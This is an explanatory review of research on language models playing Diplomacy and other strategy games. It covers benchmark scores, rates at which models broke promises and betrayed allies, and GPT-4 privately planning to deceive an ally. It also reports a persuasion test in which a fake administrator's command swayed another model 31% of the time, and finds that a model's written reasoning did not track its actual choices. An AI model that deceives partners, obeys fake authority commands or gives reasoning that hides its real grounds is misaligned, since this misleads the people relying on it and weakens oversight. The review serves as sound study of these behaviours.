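In the benchmark, the tested model always plays France, and six copies of Devstral-Small, a 24-billion-parameter model from the French company Mistral, play the other powers. Each model plays 20 games with three rounds of negotiation per turn, and the games stop at the end of 1925. The score is

$$\text{score} = Y + C + W\,(25 - Y_{\text{win}})$$

where $Y$ is the number of years France survives (at most 25), $C$ is its final number of centres, and $W$ is 1 if France wins and 0 otherwise. $Y_{\text{win}}$ is the year of the win, and the reported scores fit years counted from 1900. A France that survives to the end with 12 centres scores 37. If it wins in 1920 with 18 centres, it scores 25 + 18 + 5 = 48.

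| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| o3 | 41.2 ± 3.1 |
| Kimi-K2 | 40.6 ± 3.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 39.5 ± 2.7 |
| o4-mini | 39.1 ± 2.6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 39.0 ± 2.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 38.1 ± 2.5 |
| Qwen3 235B | 35.4 ± 2.1 |
| Command A | 32.8 ± 1.3 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 32.3 ± 1.1 |
| Qwen3 30B | 31.6 ± 1.3 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 31.1 ± 1.1 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 29.4 ± 1.0 |

The benchmark clearly separates strong models from weak ones, but the top six are too close to rank. The scores correlate at 0.65 with the models' ratings on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. General ability therefore seems to explain much of the difference in scores, though twelve models are a small sample.

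The choice of opponents limits what these scores can show about alliances. Devstral-Small is about the same size as Mistral Small, which came second to last. A strong model may be able to beat six such opponents without needing an ally.

Most models wrote more invalid orders as they gained units, although o3's error rate hardly rose. A large power has more units to help its allies with, but most models are also more likely to get its orders wrong.

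### Ratings of allies and enemies

At the start of a game, models mostly rate each other as neutral. As a power gains centres, its ratings of the others fall steeply, and by the end it tends to treat everyone as an enemy. Claude Opus 4 was the only exception. The other powers' ratings of the growing power stay closer to neutral.

The other powers need roughly the opposite, since a neighbour that still rates a 14-centre power as neutral is unlikely to be organising a coalition against it.

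The leader's falling ratings fit the planning account, because the leader can win only by taking other powers' centres. But the ratings could also fall because a power usually grows by attacking others, which makes them its enemies. A drop before an attack could be part of a plan, while a drop afterwards would only reflect what had happened. Duffy and colleagues give average ratings by number of centres, which don't show whether the drop came before or after the attack.

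Some models also misjudged how others rated them. GPT-4o gave a lower rating than it received in over 40% of its relationships, and Llama 4 Maverick gave a higher one in about 40%. For Kimi-K2, Grok 4 and DeepSeek, the two ratings matched 60–70% of the time. Llama 4 Maverick scored only about two points less than o3 despite overestimating its friends, perhaps because the weaker opponents seldom took advantage.

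### Whether obligations held o3 back

o3 and Kimi-K2 had almost the same score, but the other powers rated o3 much more warmly, even when it had a large army. Duffy and colleagues suggested that these good relations might have slowed o3 down by making it reluctant to take centres from its allies. To explore this, they ran the same benchmark for both models without any messages.

| | o3's lead over Kimi-K2 | p-value | Approximate 95% interval |
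|---|---|---|---|
| With messages | 0.65 | 0.79 | −4.1 to 5.4 |
| Without messages | 3.1 | 0.021 | 0.5 to 5.7 |

The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if the two models were equally good. The paper gives the leads and the p-values, and the intervals can be calculated from them. Duffy and colleagues conclude that o3 is significantly stronger when it isn't constrained by negotiated obligations.

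The figures don't establish this. One lead is statistically significant and the other isn't, but the claim depends on the difference between them, which is 2.45 points. A p-value of 0.79 corresponds to a gap of about 0.27 standard errors, and a p-value of 0.021 to about 2.31. The standard error of the difference is therefore

$$\sqrt{\left(\frac{0.65}{0.27}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{3.1}{2.31}\right)^2} \approx 2.8$$

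The change in o3's lead is less than one standard error. A change that large would appear by chance almost 40% of the time even if messages made no difference. The true lead with messages could easily also be 3.1 points.

Even if the change is real, it may have more to do with Kimi-K2 than with o3. With messages, o3 scored 41.2 and Kimi-K2 scored 40.6. For games without messages, Duffy and colleagues report only o3's lead of 3.1 points, which could have two explanations. If o3 rose to 43.7 while Kimi-K2 stayed at 40.6, obligations had been holding o3 back. But if o3 stayed at 41.2 and Kimi-K2 fell to 38.1, Kimi-K2 had been gaining from its messages. The second explanation is quite plausible, since Kimi-K2 was good at frightening Devstral-Small into giving way.

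If obligations did lower o3's score, that would be evidence against the planning account. A planner keeps a promise only while it expects to benefit. The promise may stop it from taking a centre this turn, but shouldn't lower the score it expects over the whole game. o3 would have to be misjudging the value of its alliances, or keeping promises for some other reason, such as training to be honest. That would be surprising, since o3 won the public contest partly by double-dealing. The study didn't check whether o3 kept its promises.

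A more direct test would start from positions in which o3 has promised to leave a weak neighbour alone. A researcher could delete the promise from the conversation, run the turn many times with and without it, and count how often o3 attacks.

### Replaying a single turn

The harness can already run such a test. Duffy and colleagues save a position and replay one turn 30 to 120 times under different conditions, a method they call Critical State Analysis. It takes about an eightieth of the text that the same number of full games would need, and an experiment with 120 replays can cost less than $10. They used it to study persuasion and prompts, but not betrayal.

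For the persuasion experiment, the researchers set up a game position set in 1920 in which every other power considered Turkey an enemy. DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-4.1-mini played Turkey, and Mistral Small played all the others. The researchers told Turkey to improve its relations in one round of talks, using one of six methods: reason, a sincere apology, lies, an appeal to empathy, an appeal to fairness, or a fake administrator's command that the recipient supposedly had to obey. They tried each method 20 times with each model and counted a success whenever a power raised its rating of Turkey above "enemy".

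The fake command worked 31% of the time and lies 11%. Apologies also worked noticeably better than reason, empathy or fairness, which had almost no effect. GPT-4.1-mini could hardly change anyone's rating without the fake command.

The researchers came up with the lies, so the experiment doesn't show that models choose to lie. It is better evidence of how the listener responds to persuasion. Turkey's position was the same whichever method it used, and it could apologize without meaning it, so a listener trying to win should have cared mainly about whether peace with Turkey was in its interest. Mistral Small responded to expressions of regret but hardly at all to arguments. This looks more like the conversational habit of accepting apologies than like calculation. But this is only one small model, and the move from "enemy" to "unfriendly" may not have changed any orders.

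### How much of the play comes from the prompt

By default, the smaller models played very passively. Mistral Small ordered its units to hold 58.9% of the time, although its instructions told it to win and discouraged holding. The researchers wrote three increasingly aggressive sets of instructions.

| Instructions | Examples of the wording | Mistral Small's hold orders |
|---|---|---|
| Original | | 58.9% |
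| Version 1 | "Support YOUR OWN attacks first... Support allies' moves second" | 45.8% |
| Version 2 | "Nearly every hold is a wasted turn" | 40.8% |
| Version 3 | "Your units are conquistadors, not castle guards" | 24.1% |

Devstral-Small, playing France, won three games out of ten with the original instructions. With the third version, it won nine out of ten and captured nearly twice as many centres.

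The scoring and the board stayed the same, and the original instructions were already to win, so a planner that understood the game should hardly have changed its play. These models changed theirs a great deal and won more as a result, so they evidently hadn't been working out which orders would help them. This favours the imitation account, at least for small models from 2025.

However, the new prompts also contained advice. Version 2 included the correct and useful point that even a failed move can force an enemy to defend. A planner that knew little about Diplomacy would play better with such advice. A cleaner experiment would change only the tone, by calling the units conquistadors without explaining why attacking helps. The same doubt applies to GPT-5, which improved sharply under an aggressive prompt, according to Every. Without the prompt, it may have lacked either the knowledge or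 the inclination to attack.

The first version also told models to put their own attacks ahead of their allies'. A model that follows this instruction may desert an ally without weighing the consequences. The betrayal rate reported in any study of language models therefore depends partly on the study's prompt.

In another experiment, the researchers removed the record of earlier orders from the text that Devstral-Small read before choosing its moves. More of its orders succeeded, because models tended to be influenced by their orders from previous turns. An agent that has supported the same neighbour for three turns might do so again because that order appears three times in the text it reads, which would look like loyalty to an observer.

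### Which promises the models kept

To measure betrayal rates, Duffy and colleagues had four models each play France in eight games and used two copies of GPT-4o as judges. The first judge also sorted the promises into four types. If it found several at once, the researchers used the one it was most confident about.

| Share of promises broken | Non-aggression or protection | Staying out of a conflict | Joint attack | Support |
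|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18.9% | 10.4% | 59.8% | 65.8% |
| Qwen3 | 34.1% | 25.3% | 62.3% | 74.4% |
| Mistral Small | 28.7% | 23.2% | 78.1% | 76.0% |
| Kimi-K2 | 49.3% | 29.9% | 61.6% | 71.8% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash broke 35.2% of its promises and Kimi-K2 broke 51.2%, with the other two models in between. Kimi-K2's rate was higher mainly because it attacked, or helped to attack, powers it had promised to leave alone. The types of promises it made explain little of the difference. Nearly half were offers of a joint attack, which every model usually broke, but with the same mix of promises as Gemini, Kimi-K2 would still have broken about 48%.

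All four models broke promises of attack and support most often, which the researchers interpret as an "emergent understanding of strategic cost". On their reading, the models make promises that are easy to keep and break those that would limit their freedom. A simpler explanation is that some promises are harder to carry out than others. France can keep a promise of non-aggression by doing nothing, whereas a promise of support requires one particular order, correctly written, on the right turn. A model that orders more than half of its units to hold will therefore keep most promises of non-aggression and break most promises of support, even without any understanding of strategic cost. The harness makes support harder still by not listing the possible supports for other powers' units. The second judge also counted a failure to act as a broken promise.

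The models also broke more promises to their immediate neighbours than to more distant powers. This is consistent with planning, since neighbours hold the supply centres within reach, but a model that moved its units at random would show some of the same pattern because a power can hardly attack anyone else.

The judging was fairly reliable but not precise. Three copies of GPT-4o agreed on 84% of a sample of 50 messages. Because they were copies of the same model, they may have made the same mistakes.

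Duffy and colleagues also say that sophisticated timing of betrayal shows strategic reasoning beyond pattern matching. Their figures don't support this, because they don't show whether the models waited for a large gain or a weak victim. The DeepMind researchers who let agents break agreements measured timing in this way, and found that their adapted agent waited for both.

### Threatening Italy and surrendering to Russia

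Two of Kimi-K2's games show how each of the two accounts can fit part of a model's behaviour. In the first, it played France against an Italy run by Devstral-Small. In Fall 1906 it demanded that Italy pull its armies back to Trieste and Rome. In return, it offered to send an army to Tuscany instead of further into the Alps, and to discuss a demilitarised zone. Italy complied. In Spring 1908 France attacked Rome from Tuscany. Kimi-K2 wrote in its private diary that the army in Tuscany could threaten Italy and that a fleet could support the move.

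This was a betrayal, since Italy had done what France asked and had reason to expect peace. The diary gives a sound tactical reason for the attack, as the planning account predicts, but it doesn't show that France already had the attack in mind when it made the offer more than a year earlier.

In the second game, Kimi-K2 played Turkey and o3 played Russia. o3 demanded Constantinople in exchange for a ceasefire. Kimi-K2 agreed, although it could have defended itself, and o3 then moved on Ankara as well. By Fall 1905 Kimi-K2 had one unit left. o3 asked it to disband the unit, promising an honourable exit and no harassment in future games. Kimi-K2 accepted, and as a parting gift told o3 about Italy's plans.

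Neither model would remember this game in a later one, so o3's promise was worthless. People who play each other regularly have reason to make such offers, and both models were probably imitating them. The parting gift is also hard to explain as planning, because nothing that happened afterwards could help Turkey.

Duffy and colleagues think Kimi-K2 bullies weak models and submits to strong ones. That is possible, but the two games also differ in the country Kimi-K2 played and the strength of its position. The published prompts also don't tell a model which models it is facing. Kimi-K2 may instead threaten others when it is winning and plead when it is losing.

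### Rewarding peace instead of conquest

Changing the reward tests planning better than changing the wording does. *Welfare Diplomacy* (Mukobi, Erlebach and colleagues, 2023) did this with models that are now several generations old. In its version of the game, nobody wins by reaching 18 centres. Each year, every player earns one point for each centre it has beyond its number of units, and it tries to maximise its total before the game ends on a fixed date. A power with five centres and three units earns two points a year. If it disbands all three units, it earns five but can't defend itself.

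All seven players can therefore do well together, which is impossible in the ordinary game. The researchers proved this for a simplified map on which every player starts next to one unowned centre. If there are at least six players, they can all take their centres and disarm in the same year, and no single player can gain by cheating, because the others will rebuild and take the cheat's centres. The exception is disarming two years before the last, when a cheat would have time to seize undefended centres but the others would have no time to retaliate. Disarming early earns everyone more points, but it only works if the players are ready to punish a cheat.

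Seven copies of a language model played each ten-year game. GPT-4 collected the most points, followed by Claude 2.0, while many of the other models did no better than a player choosing orders at random. In the five GPT-4 games that the researchers read closely, every player took some unowned centres, soon began to disband its units and never rearmed. GPT-4 players in ordinary Diplomacy took centres from each other much more often. Allowing more rounds of messages raised the models' points.

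So GPT-4 responded to the change in reward, as the planning account predicts. But the researchers also had to explain the new rules, so the prompt now covered welfare as well as conquest. A model that imitates would probably write and act more peacefully after reading this, regardless of the reward.

In a second experiment, Mukobi and colleagues added an exploiter. It played like the GPT-4 agents until the others had ten or fewer units between them, or until three years had passed. It then switched to a no-press agent trained by reinforcement learning and started conquering. Once it had more than ten centres, or two years remained, it switched back, disbanded its units and collected points. A single exploiter was able to benefit by harming the others.

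The GPT-4 players hardly reacted. In one game, the exploiter, Germany, had just taken one of England's home centres. England, which had no units left, wrote in its private reasoning that it was heartening to see powers such as Germany upholding their non-aggression pacts. In another, Russia took every centre Turkey owned, and Turkey concluded that disbanding its army had been a success.

The proof relies on players punishing anyone who cheats, but GPT-4 played peacefully without punishing cheats. A planner would have disarmed only as far as it could trust its neighbours or deter them. GPT-4 wasn't copying typical Diplomacy players either. The researchers asked members of the online Diplomacy community how people would play under these rules. They expected late betrayals and thought a lasting agreement among all seven players extremely unlikely, though they were guessing, since nobody had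 yet played this version. Still, GPT-4's trust probably didn't come from records of Diplomacy, and perhaps came from its training as an agreeable assistant. The imitation account needs to allow for the manners a chatbot has learned that most players of the game don't share.

GPT-4 was more deceptive in ordinary Diplomacy. Playing as England, it received alliance offers from both France and Germany, and wrote privately that it would "play along with Germany for now" while preparing for a surprise move if needed. The software had each model write its reasoning, then its intended orders, then its messages, so GPT-4 wrote this plan before it replied to Germany. The plan is therefore better evidence of intent than o3's diary entry in the public contest, which described a deception after it happened. In another game, Austria told Russia that it was leaving Galicia as a demilitarised zone, then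 ordered a second army into it.

However, GPT-4 players also often told a victim that they were about to move into one of its centres, and described the move as defensive. Germany did this to France before attacking Brest. A planner would gain nothing from the warning, so the model seems to have been imitating how governments talk about their wars, whether or not this helped the attack.

### Adding memory and long-term goals

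In *Richelieu*, Guan, Kong and colleagues (2024) kept the game's rules unchanged and built a more elaborate agent around GPT-4 and other language models. On each turn, the agent assesses who its friends and enemies are and what they want. It then sets an intermediate goal, such as weakening Russia, and compares this goal with similar situations in its memory. Before replying to another player, it assesses whether that player is lying and whether it needs to deceive them. It fills its memory by playing against copies of itself and recording how well its goals turned out, while the underlying language model stays the same.

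The researchers added these parts one at a time and had three copies of the agent play against four copies of Cicero.

| Version of the agent | Games won | Games lost or eliminated |
|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 0.4% | 94.6% |
| + judging other players | 0.7% | 87.5% |
| + intermediate goals | 3.3% | 65.3% |
| + questions before negotiating | 3.8% | 57.3% |
| + memory and reflection | 5.2% | 48.7% |
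| + self-play | 6.7% | 44.4% |

Intermediate goals made the biggest difference, which suggests that GPT-4 by itself did little long-term planning. This agrees with the researchers' observation that language models tend to prefer short-term gains. The questions about lying and deception helped Richelieu survive, but if the figures come from about 1,000 games, as is usual in the study, the increase in wins from 3.3% to 3.8% could be chance. So could Richelieu's final lead over Cicero, which won about 6.1% of the time.

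One pair of games shows how self-play may have helped Richelieu. In both, it played France and was at war with Austria, while Russia was close to defeating Turkey. Without memories from self-play, Richelieu refused Austria's offer of peace, and Russia went on to win. With those memories, Richelieu offered Austria peace despite winning their war, arranged an exchange of Naples and Munich, and encouraged Austria to turn on Russia. France finished that game with the most centres.

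A planner would choose the new alliance, and Richelieu formed it because of its experience in earlier games. But its instructions already told it to form alliances against any country that grows too strong, to divide its enemies, and to deceive others when that serves its goals. Richelieu needs no human game data, as Guan and colleagues emphasise, but its instructions draw on books and articles by human players. Self-play may have taught Richelieu when to follow the instructions, but self-play can't show that an agent would discover alliances or deception without being told about them.

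Reinforcement learning goes further by changing the model itself. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes language models trained this way on Duffy and colleagues' harness, at a cost of about $30,000. One run improved the model's play and another didn't. Researchers could track broken promises during such training to see whether betrayal becomes more common as a model learns to win, though they would need more than two runs.

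### Giving one agent an oracle

*Symbolic Reasoning Frameworks Trigger Memory-Mediated Ecosystem Dynamics in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Chan, 2026) used a much more capable model, Claude Opus 4.6, in a variant of Diplomacy set among the Warring States of ancient China. Seven copies of the model each played one state. A state won by holding 14 of the 27 centres, or the most centres after 20 rounds. Each copy had a character based on historical sources. Qin, for example, was good at attacking but bad at keeping allies' trust.

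Chan varied the instructions for only one agent, Han, the smallest and weakest state. Before each set of orders, Han had to interpret a passage from the I Ching (a Chinese book of divination), three tarot cards, or an I Ching passage with its English commentary scrambled. In the control games, it answered ordinary strategic questions instead. After every game, all seven agents wrote down lessons and carried them into the next.

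| Han's instructions | Games | Most frequent winners |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic questions | 11 | Yan 7, Zhao 2 |
| I Ching | 10 | Yan 4, Chu 4 |
| Tarot | 10 | Qin 5, Yan 3 |
| Scrambled I Ching | 10 | Qi 5 |

Han never won, but which state benefited seemed to depend on Han's instructions. Chan calculated that differences this large would arise by chance about once in a thousand times. That calculation treats the games as independent, but they weren't. Each row is a single series in which the agents remembered earlier games, so one lesson from the second game could have helped the same state win the next eight. Chan acknowledges the problem and found good evidence of it. In four series with the I Ching, the share of games in which Chu invaded Qin's homeland ranged from 40% to 100%. The share depended on how many games the agents remembered, and the oracle had no detectable effect on it.

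Chan also tested Han's choices without any memory. He took 40 positions and asked the model for orders eight times with each of three prompts (the I Ching, tarot and strategic questions), for a total of 960 requests. The share of hold orders was about the same with all three prompts. Tarot changed the choice of moves slightly more than chance would, but the I Ching didn't.

The planning account predicts that new wording with the same payoffs should make little difference, and Opus 4.6 mostly behaved that way in this test. The contrast with Mistral Small may reflect six months or more of progress, but the prompts weren't comparable, because Duffy and colleagues' prompts gave advice about how to win and a hexagram doesn't. A fixed habit could also explain why changing the oracle made little difference. In the control games, Han held its position in 44% of its orders, and Chan regards this caution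 as a default tendency of the model rather than a good strategy.

With the I Ching, Han mentioned the hexagram in its written reasoning for 77% of its orders. Yet the hexagram's advice to advance, wait or cooperate had no detectable effect on whether Han did so. The model wrote that the oracle had guided its decisions, but it apparently made them on other grounds. Other private plans, such as a diary entry about deceiving an ally, could be just as unconnected to the orders that follow them.

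Han also proposed peace or an alliance in 76–91% of its messages, depending on the instructions, and kept 96–100% of its promises of peace. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the most reliable of Duffy and colleagues' models, broke about one in ten of its promises to stay out of a conflict. The difference may be partly because Chan gave Han only two armies and powerful neighbours. Han had little to gain from attacking anyone, and it could keep the peace by leaving its armies where they were.

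## How the messages of language models compare with those of human players

If language models form alliances and betray them because they imitate people, their messages should sound like those of human players. Testing this requires a record of how people write to their allies, including allies they are about to attack.

### How people write before a betrayal

In *Linguistic Harbingers of Betrayal* (2015), Niculae, Kumar and colleagues analysed 145,000 messages from 249 online games between people. They treated two players as friends if they had supported each other's units repeatedly over at least three seasons, and counted a betrayal if the friendship ended in at least two hostile acts. They matched each friendship that ended in betrayal with one of similar length, at a similar stage of the game, that did not. They compared the messages sent before the last act of support, while the victim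 was still cooperating.

The future betrayers wrote more positively than both their victims and players in lasting friendships. They also used fewer words about future plans, such as "next" and "thereafter", perhaps because they knew the partnership would not last. In lasting friendships, the two sides were about equal on both measures. Future betrayers were slightly more polite than their victims over the whole friendship, though this could be chance (p = 0.09). Just before the break, this pattern reversed as the betrayers became less polite and the victims more polite.

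These signs are too weak to be much use to a player. A program that used them to predict whether a friendship would end in betrayal was right 57% of the time, compared with 52% by chance. Niculae and colleagues also tried to predict when a betrayal would come, by identifying the season just before the last friendly act. Their program scored 0.31 on F1, a measure that combines the share of warnings that were correct with the share of betrayals caught. Only 14% of seasons fit that description, so a program that warned of betrayal every season would have scored about 0.25.

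The researchers point out that their program anticipated betrayals better than the victims, who did not expect them. But this result follows from how the researchers chose the cases, because a player who noticed the danger and attacked first would appear in their data as the betrayer.

### How often people lie, and how often others notice

In *It Takes Two to Lie*, Peskov, Cheng and colleagues (2020) studied 12 games in which senders marked whether each message was a lie and recipients marked whether they believed it. About 5% of the 17,289 messages were lies, and recipients missed most of them, as players also did in the later games with Cicero.

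Wongkamjan and colleagues, who trained their lie detector on Peskov's games, found that lies about particular moves made up less than 1.7% of all messages, so most of the human players' lies were about something else.

The 5% is the share of messages that were lies, so it can't be compared directly with the 35–51% of promises that language models broke in the study by Duffy and colleagues. For example, a player who sends 100 messages, makes ten promises and breaks four has broken 40% of them. If only two of those promises were insincere, and the player told no other lies, 2% of the player's messages were lies.

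### Sorting messages into tactics

Li, Ng and colleagues (2025) directly compared human players with language models in *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*. They sorted messages into eight tactics, adapting a scheme that Jaidka, Ahuja and Ng (2023), in *It Takes Two to Negotiate*, had applied to Peskov's games.

Suppose England has failed to help France hold Belgium. England writes, "Sorry about Belgium. I had to cover the North Sea because Russia has built another fleet. I'll support you back in this spring." France answers, "You've been fair with me until now, and I'd rather work with you than anyone. I'm nervous about Brest, though." England replies, "Nobody can reach Brest. You're safe there."

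| Tactic | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Game move | Plans, thoughts or goals about a move | "I'll support you back in this spring" |
| Reasoning | Speculation, or reasons for a past or future move | "I had to cover the North Sea because..." |
| Sharing information | News about a third player | "Russia has built another fleet" |
| Rapport | Building trust between the two players | "I'd rather work with you than anyone" |
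| Apology | Regret about a past move | "Sorry about Belgium" |
| Compliment | Praise for the recipient or their moves | "You've been fair with me until now" |
| Personal thoughts | The sender's opinions or feelings | "I'm nervous about Brest" |
| Reassurance | Encouragement about the recipient's position | "You're safe there" |

A message can have several labels. England's first message, for example, counts as an apology, reasoning, shared information and a game move. The labels don't depend on whether a message is true. If England has a fleet in the Channel, next to Brest, its reassurance is a lie but gets the same label as an honest one.

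Li and colleagues had too many messages to label by hand, so they used Qwen3-8B, a small language model from Alibaba, to label them. They tested it on 128 messages that three of the researchers had labelled, measuring agreement on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement among the three researchers averaged 0.68. The models they tried as labellers agreed with the researchers moderately well, and much better than paid crowd workers did. Qwen3-8B did best when it had both written instructions and examples.

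However, people wrote all 128 messages, so the judge may make different mistakes with messages from language models. Some of the published labels also look wrong. One sample message from a model includes a hope that the game is going well, a worry about the Balkans and an offer to work together. The paper labels this message as an apology and a reassurance, but not as personal thoughts.

The labels make sense if someone mixed up their order. In the numbered list of questions the judge answered, the fourth was about compliments (including greetings) and the seventh was about personal thoughts, but the paper's table lists apologies fourth and reassurance seventh. If the same mistake affected the analysis, its results for these four tactics are under the wrong names. The other four tactics have the same position in both lists, so their results would be unaffected.

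### Which tactics went with success

The researchers then had the judge label the messages in 4,000 human games from webDiplomacy, chosen to include experienced players. Players who used any of the eight tactics tended to gain more centres that year. The correlation was strongest for game moves (0.24) and rapport (0.20), but a correlation of 0.24 accounts for only about 6% of the variation in centres gained.

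Players who write more also use more of every tactic. When Li and colleagues controlled for message length, discussing moves and building rapport were still associated with gains, while reasoning and sharing information were associated with slightly worse results. Programs that used the tactics and message length to predict whether a player would gain a centre were correct about 61% of the time, compared with 50% for always guessing the more common outcome.

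Eventual winners also negotiated more than losers in equally strong positions. Among players with five centres, winners used about 20 tactics a year and losers about 12.5.

None of this shows that the messages caused the gains, because an existing alliance could explain both. Two players who already trust each other have more moves to discuss and can take centres together. A player without allies has less to write about and worse prospects, however well they write.

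### Where the models differed from people

To compare models with people, Li and colleagues took 1,000 negotiations from the human games. They gave a model the position, the recent orders and the conversation so far, and asked it to write one player's next message. They told the model to get the other player to make moves that would benefit its own position.

They tested three fairly small models: Llama 3.1 8B, a version of Llama trained on the output of DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, and Mistral's Magistral, which has 24 billion parameters. For each model, they calculated how often each tactic appeared per sentence, which gives a list of eight numbers, $\mathbf{m}$. They did the same for people, giving $\mathbf{h}$, and measured the difference as

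$$1 - \frac{\mathbf{m}\cdot\mathbf{h}}{\lVert\mathbf{m}\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{h}\rVert}$$

This measure, the cosine distance, is zero when a model uses the tactics in the same proportions as people do. For example, if people use two tactics at rates of 0.4 and 0.2, and a model uses them at rates of 0.2 and 0.1, the cosine distance is zero even though the model uses both tactics half as often. The researchers therefore also calculated the straight-line distance, which is 0.22 in this example.

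Magistral's messages were the most similar to those of human players. The R1-trained model's were the least similar, especially in how often they discussed moves or shared information. In one sample message, the R1-trained model praised the alliance's naval strength and promised continued cooperation, but didn't suggest any orders. According to Li and colleagues, the models relied on stock phrases about partnership, while people joked, complained, hedged and changed their minds. One human player wrote about a rival, "as long as they die, I'm content".

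The size of the gap is uncertain because of how the researchers calculated the rates. The judge recorded only whether a tactic was present, and the researchers divided the result by the number of sentences. A model that offers reassurance once in five sentences therefore scores 0.2, while a person who does so once in two sentences scores 0.5. Differences in length may explain some of the apparent differences in tactics.

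### Training the models on human messages

Li and colleagues next tried to make the models negotiate more like people by fine-tuning each one (training it further) on 18,420 turns of human dialogue from phases in which a player's centre count rose. The models moved only slightly towards the human mix of tactics. The researchers report a 2.2% reduction in cosine distance for the R1-trained model, which changed the most, and 0.7% for Magistral.

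The models' vocabulary hardly changed either. The researchers counted words in three groups, one of which covers social ties, commitment, authority and politeness.

| Rate of words in this group | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.455 | 0.438 | 0.317 |
| Magistral | 0.505 | 0.513 | 0.317 |
| R1-trained Llama | 0.630 | 0.642 | 0.317 |

All three models used these words much more often than people did, and fine-tuning slightly increased the difference for two of them.

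A more human mix of tactics doesn't make a model a better negotiator. In one sample, the fine-tuned R1 model promises to move an army from Belgium to Moscow and a fleet from Kiel to St Petersburg. Neither move is possible in one turn, but the message would still count as discussing a game move. Li and colleagues didn't have the fine-tuned models play games, so their study doesn't show whether the training would help them win.

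### What the wording says about the cause

The imitation account predicts that models will write like people. The planning account predicts the same when models have to persuade people, because a planner would benefit from using familiar phrases that its readers trust. Cicero both planned and imitated. Its planner chose its orders, while its excuses, such as the one in *AI Finds A Way* about missing a message, probably came from human games. Even if a model's messages were indistinguishable from a person's, readers couldn't tell from them how it had decided whom to attack.

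If a model doesn't write like a Diplomacy player, that is some, but not very strong, evidence that it isn't copying Diplomacy players, because it may be copying them poorly. Li and colleagues fine-tuned models on thousands of players' messages, and the models still sounded quite different from the players.

Models may also be imitating texts such as press releases and business emails. A message about "mutual goals" and a "strong partnership" would fit easily into either, but it doesn't sound much like a person playing a board game. Models could have applied this style to Diplomacy because the game is about governments.

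Assistant training is another likely source. A base model has learned only to predict text. Developers usually train it further to follow instructions and give answers that people approve of, which changes how it writes. In *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025), a base version of Llama 3.1 came closest overall to human writing in English. *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (2026) tested seven instruction-trained models, and none matched the linguistic features of human writing, even when given up to three human examples. The paper suggests instruction training as one cause but can't confirm this because it didn't test base models for comparison.

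Assistant training also affects how well models predict what people will do. In *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) compared how well base models and their assistant versions predicted about 10,000 human decisions in repeated games of bargaining, persuasion and cooperation. The base model did better in 213 of 235 comparisons. The assistant versions did better in one-off games and in the first round of longer ones, before the players had any history with each other.

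Shapira and colleagues conclude that assistant training shifts models towards behaviour that people approve of, and away from the retaliation and reciprocity that develop over repeated play. Their models predicted people's choices rather than playing themselves, but the shift could help explain why the GPT-4 players in Welfare Diplomacy kept disarming while a neighbour took their centres.

A model also doesn't have to sound human to deceive people. *Hidden in Plain Text* (Kao, Vats and Davis, 2026) studied Mafia, a game in which two secret killers try to avoid discovery. GPT-4o wrote about 110 words per message, and human players wrote six. A second language model read the transcripts and named at least one killer in 52% of its attempts for GPT-4o's games and 59% for human games. That difference could easily be chance, but GPT-4o's unusual style evidently didn't make its killers easier for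 the second model to identify. By contrast, people suspected Cicero more often than they suspected each other, although *More Victories, Less Cooperation* found that it broke fewer promises per message.

### A comparison that could separate the causes

In *Tells of a Lying Machine*, Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026) took 200 points in recorded games of Werewolf, a game much like Mafia, and asked six models to write the next message. They gave the models the same public conversation each time but changed their secret role. Models used more words of certainty and emotional emphasis when they were wolves posing as villagers than when they really were villagers. The researchers caution that, without human players for comparison, they can't tell whether this is peculiar to language models.

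A similar experiment in Diplomacy could include people. Researchers would give the same position and conversation to experienced players, a base model, its assistant version, and a copy trained with reinforcement learning to win. Each would write to an ally twice, once with a private plan to keep the alliance and once with a plan to attack. If the base model wrote like the players and the assistant version didn't, assistant training would probably explain the difference. If the models became more cheerful and wrote less about the future before an attack, as the betrayers in Niculae and colleagues' study did, they would probably have learned this from people, because a planner would have no reason to give such a warning to a reader who might notice it.

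The researchers could then vary who receives the messages. One ally might ignore compliments and apologies but respond to a sound offer of support, while another might do the reverse. The researchers wouldn't tell the model which kind of ally it had, but it would have several turns to find out. A model that was planning its messages should stop complimenting the first ally once compliments have had no effect, whereas one that was only repeating the way people or assistants talk would probably continue.

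Researchers could rewrite the model's messages in a different style, keeping every offer and promise the same, and let the model choose its orders again. If it still attacks the same ally on the same turn, the style of its messages had little effect on the decision to betray.

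## Whether the same behaviour appears outside Diplomacy

The rules of Diplomacy allow lying, all seven players know this, and nobody suffers outside the game, so lying in it isn't misconduct. A language model might therefore lie readily when playing Austria but never when running someone's business, just as an honest person can bluff at poker.

The game also makes betrayal hard to avoid because only one player can win outright, whereas business partners can both keep doing well for years. Models have also been trained on a great deal of writing about Diplomacy, including advice on when to betray an ally, so they may be repeating the standard strategy for this particular game.

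Even if all of this is right, the Diplomacy results still show what models can do. They are much weaker evidence of when a model would deceive a partner outside a game that invites deception. Evidence from other settings is most useful when the rules don't license deception, the strategy is less familiar, and both partners can gain by continuing to cooperate. None of the studies below meets all three conditions, but some come closer than Diplomacy does.

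### Separating the plan, the promise and the action

In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had language models play six simple games from economics. In one, the diner's dilemma, five people split a restaurant bill equally. Each orders either a cheap dish, which costs $2 and gives $5 worth of enjoyment, or an expensive one, which costs $8 and gives $10 worth. Switching to the expensive dish gives a diner $5 more enjoyment and adds $6 to the bill. The diner pays only a fifth of that $6, or $1.20, and so gains $3.80 whatever the others order. But if all five order the expensive dish, each comes out $2 ahead, compared with $3 if all had ordered the cheap one.

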